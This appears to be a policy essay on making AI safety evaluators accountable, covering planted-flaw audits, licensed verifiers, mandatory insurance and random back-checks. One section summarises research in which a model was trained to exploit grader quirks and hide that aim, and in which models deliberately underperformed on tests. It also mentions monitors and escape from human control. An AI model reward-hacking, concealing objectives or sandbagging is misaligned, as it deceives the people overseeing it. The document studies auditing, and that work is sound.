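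Courts are a poor place to settle these arguments. Dattani et al. (2026) point out in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that courts are slow and that most cases end in settlements that lawyers draft without an expert investigation of what went wrong. According to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, who is liable when an approved AI system causes harm is "almost entirely unresolved", and the uncertainty discourages people from becoming evaluators. One assessor Fathom interviewed wants special insurance for the profession. That would solve the problem of evaluators' limited assets, but an evaluator's insurer would then bear most of the penalty and would have to check how carefully the evaluator worked.

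### Planting flaws to test the evaluator

A sponsor can find out whether an evaluator misses things without waiting for an accident. It can train flaws into some copies of a model, mix them with sound copies and see which ones the evaluator reports. Since the sponsor knows which copies are flawed, the two sides have no need to argue in court about what the evaluator missed.

Anthropic published an exercise of this kind in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Its researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed automatic graders would score highly, including exploiting the graders' known quirks, and to conceal that aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth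 team could only send the model questions, and failed to find it.

Later investigators had less success. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI agent playing the same game found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the company combined the findings of many agents. In December, researchers at the British AI Security Institute and elsewhere published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests under certain conditions. Another team couldn't reliably tell these from the honest ones. If money depends on the result, the exercise has to include honest models, since otherwise an evaluator could pass by declaring every model faulty.

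These exercises tested what investigators could find, but none varied anyone's pay, so they don't show whether a penalty would lead investigators to find more. They do show that a penalty doesn't help an evaluator that lacks the access it needs. An evaluator in the fourth team's position would probably fail however much money it stood to lose, and a developer that controls access can decide whether its evaluator succeeds.

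Where access is good, planted flaws separate careful evaluators from careless ones quite well. Suppose an evaluator examines five copies, each with a planted flaw, and a careful search finds each flaw with probability 0.8 and a careless one with probability 0.3. If the contract pays a bonus for finding at least four, a careful evaluator earns it 74% of the time and a careless one 3%. But the sponsor has to pay for five extra assessments, and about a quarter of careful evaluators lose the bonus through bad luck.

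The evaluator also must not be able to tell which copy is the real product. AI is a small field, and people usually know when a big model has just finished training, so an evaluator could search hard only in the copies it recognizes as fakes, or deliberately go easy on the real model. The planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, as they were for Mahmud's AI reviewers. A company that trains a dangerous flaw into a powerful model also has to make sure that copy never gets out.

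### Licensed verifiers and who chooses them

American lawmakers have been more interested in licensing evaluators than in changing what evaluators are paid for. Under the most popular plan, the government sets safety goals and licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check whether developers meet them.

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, federal | Very large developers must retain a licensed verifier | Introduced in July 2026, pending in a House committee in September |
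| SB 813, California | Certified developers would have earned a shield from some lawsuits | Failed in 2026 |
| Connecticut's AI law | A pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates help a company in court without fully shielding it | Enacted in spring 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act is the most ambitious of these. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the verifier would continually assess whether a developer's safety framework and precautions keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. A federal official would license and oversee the verifiers. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, "very large" depends on revenue and AI spending, with thresholds of $5 billion and $10 billion, so the duty would fall on only a few companies. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists two Republicans and two Democrats as sponsors, in addition to the Republican who introduced the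 bill. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) argues that these plans are wrong to have developers pay the verifiers. He argues that a verifier who depends on developers for repeat business will be lenient, and that developers will look for the most lenient one. Competition among verifiers then lowers standards, as it did among credit rating agencies. Supporters reply that the government can revoke a bad verifier's licence. Weil answers that officials would need enough expertise to second-guess the verifiers, and the plans exist because governments lack that expertise. A liability shield adds to the problem, because a developer then gains from doing only what earns the certificate.

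The verifiers' defenders have a reasonable case. Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, and Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, point out that no outside body now has the job of discovering an incident like Anthropic's or requiring its disclosure, so even an imperfect verifier could be an improvement. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill because it doesn't fix technical standards in law and can adapt as knowledge improves. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* responds to the suggestion that the government should run the tests itself by saying that the necessary tests don't exist yet.

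Fathom's members don't work for the developers either. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations. It has also conceded part of Weil's argument. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom says verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for other harms, and that a competitive market suits the voluntary kind better. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, likewise says the government could let several verifiers compete, but includes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

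The record supports Weil on whether the threat of losing a licence keeps paid auditors honest. Gujarat's auditors could lose their certificates for a false report, and they still left out most of the violations. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers much better access to evidence than outside evaluators usually have now and would involve federal overseers, but verifiers with full access could still grade leniently.

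### Letting an insurer do the judging

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance and leave verification to the insurers. An insurer would pay more in claims than it expected if it underestimated the risk, and lose the customer if it overestimated it. Insurers would hire the same experts a verifier would and monitor the developer while the policy runs, and they could require repairs as a condition of renewal. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, which it could do without judging any particular model.

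The model for this is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods. It began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, and Weil thinks this still works because people who buy a toaster are also the ones it might hurt, so they insist on a safe one. Much of the danger from AI, however, falls on people who did not buy it.

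But an insurer cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $300 million of damage and a 0.01% chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $103 million a year. An insurer with $10 billion expects to pay only about $4 million a year, because the larger disaster would bankrupt it. A premium based on its own expected losses would reflect less than 4% of the expected harm. Weil accepts this limit, and notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, which no private insurer could cover. He wants insurance for the smaller harms, and expects that precautions such as stronger containment would also make the largest ones less likely.

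For larger harms, he suggests making all frontier developers share the cost when one of them causes a catastrophe, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. An article in Lawfare proposes a similar scheme for damage beyond what a single company can pay. This scheme would give each developer a reason to worry about its rivals' safety.

Developers would also still choose their insurers, so some of the problems with verifiers would return. A developer that takes the lowest of several quotes will tend to get one that understates the risk, just as a company that publishes the most flattering of several assessments overstates its safety. An experienced insurer adds a margin in case its quote is too low, but one trying to win customers in a new market may not. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists cases in which insurers underpriced risks to gain market share.

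Insurers also pay only for successful claims, so a failure that nobody can trace to the developer costs them nothing. Critics cited by Trout have found insurers encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. An insurer that knows how dangerous a model is might therefore prefer to keep that secret. Weil proposes requiring insurers to disclose their risk assessments and making them liable for false ones. Without that rule, the public would learn little from the premium.

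Weil relies on competition to keep prices accurate, but Trout, who works for an AI insurer, thinks a single specialised insurer covering the few major developers for catastrophes would work best, ideally as a mutual, which its customers own. He would also forbid "pure captives", insurers that belong to the company they insure. Dattani's article makes the same case for a mutual, which would review incidents and pay for safety research. A mutual would stop developers from shopping around, and each member would want the others to be careful because it would help pay for their accidents. But because the assessor would belong to the companies it assessed, it would probably be strict with a reckless member and much gentler about a risk that all of them were taking.

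### Whether insurers reduce risk or exclude it

Insurance can make people less careful, because someone else pays for the damage. Suppose a developer could spend $4 million on a safeguard that removes a 2% chance of a $300 million claim. The safeguard saves $6 million on average, so an uninsured developer that could afford the claim would buy it, but a fully insured developer with a fixed premium would not. Both sides would gain if the insurer offered a $5 million discount for the safeguard, but the insurer has no reason to offer it unless it can check that the safeguard works.

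Trout calls it a net regulatory effect when the insurer's efforts outweigh the customer's loss of care. Nobody disputes that this sometimes happens. Insurers helped write fire codes, organised boiler inspections and paid for crash tests, and LawAI links their work on road safety to the fall in deaths per mile during the twentieth century. But roads, cars and emergency medicine improved too, so it is unclear how much of the fall insurers caused. Trout expects the effect to be strongest for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers already punish companies whose products hurt them.

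Many insurers, however, are trying to avoid covering AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of insurers' requests. According to the think tank, insurers are doing this mainly because they can't see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. They also fear that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once.

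An exclusion is more honest than a lenient certificate because the insurer admits that it can't judge the risk. But it treats careful and careless customers alike, and gives neither a reason to improve. Also, most of these exclusions concern businesses that use AI, while Weil's proposal concerns the companies that develop it. Those companies have some insurance, but little compared with what they might owe. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of coverage.

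A few specialists offer AI coverage. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself, which is close to a small-scale version of what Weil wants. Beazley asks customers how they govern their AI before it will cover them. These policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. It will take years of claims to gather good evidence on whether they prevent failures.

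Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. CSIS says that during that time insurers' requirements largely determined how companies protected their computers, but the industry never built a way to verify those protections. A company could therefore satisfy a questionnaire without being secure. CSIS wants the government to license independent verifiers so that AI insurers don't repeat this mistake, and Freedman and Hadfield agree that insurers need a trusted outside assessment. They treat verifiers as insurers' partners, whereas Weil would put the verifier under the insurer's control.

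Requiring insurance by law doesn't make insurers good at pricing a risk they don't understand. If the required coverage is large, insurers may refuse to sell it, which turns the law into a ban. If the law allows exclusions, a developer can comply with a policy that leaves out the dangerous cases. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the government have insurers price hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. The estimates would be useful, but an insurer that doesn't sell the coverage loses nothing if its price is wrong.

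Someone also has to decide who caused the harm. The Trump administration now favours using liability to enforce AI safety. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects conflict over who pays.

### Random assignment and back-checks as the alternative

The contracts and the insurance mandate are meant to make the assessor care about failures. The Gujarat experiment instead relied mostly on removing assessors' reasons to be lenient and then checking their work.

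| Arrangement | Who pays the assessor | What triggers a gain or loss | An easy way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee plus bonus | The sponsor | A confirmed error | Exaggerate its seriousness, or share the bonus with an insider |
| Penalty for missed flaws | The developer | A missed failure becomes public | List every imaginable flaw, then keep later discoveries quiet |
| Mandatory insurance | The developer, through its premium | A successful claim | Exclude the worst risks, or hide evidence of blame |
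| Random assignment with back-checks | A central pool | A gap between the report and a repeat measurement | Find out which results someone will check |

Back-checks give feedback much sooner than insurance does. A second team can repeat a test within weeks, while an insurer may wait years for a claim and gets almost no feedback on a catastrophe that happens once in a thousand years. Back-checks also need far less capital, because a careless assessor loses part of a fee instead of paying for a disaster.

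Contracts that tie an assessor's pay to failures work for tests that someone can repeat, such as whether an attack gets past a monitor. If two teams study the same logs and agree that a model is unlikely to escape human control, they may have made the same mistake. An insurer can't measure that risk any better, but it still has money at stake after the report, when the developer updates the model or gives it new permissions.

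Congress could add the Gujarat rules to the FRONTIER Act with fairly small changes. The official who licenses verifiers could also assign them at random and pay them from a pool that developers fund. Weil's doubts about government expertise would still apply to the back-checks, but the government could hire others to repeat only a sample of the tests, as the researchers in Gujarat hired engineering colleges. With so few very large developers, it would take years to measure how biased each verifier was, but in the meantime a developer that can't choose its verifier would have no way to reward a lenient one.
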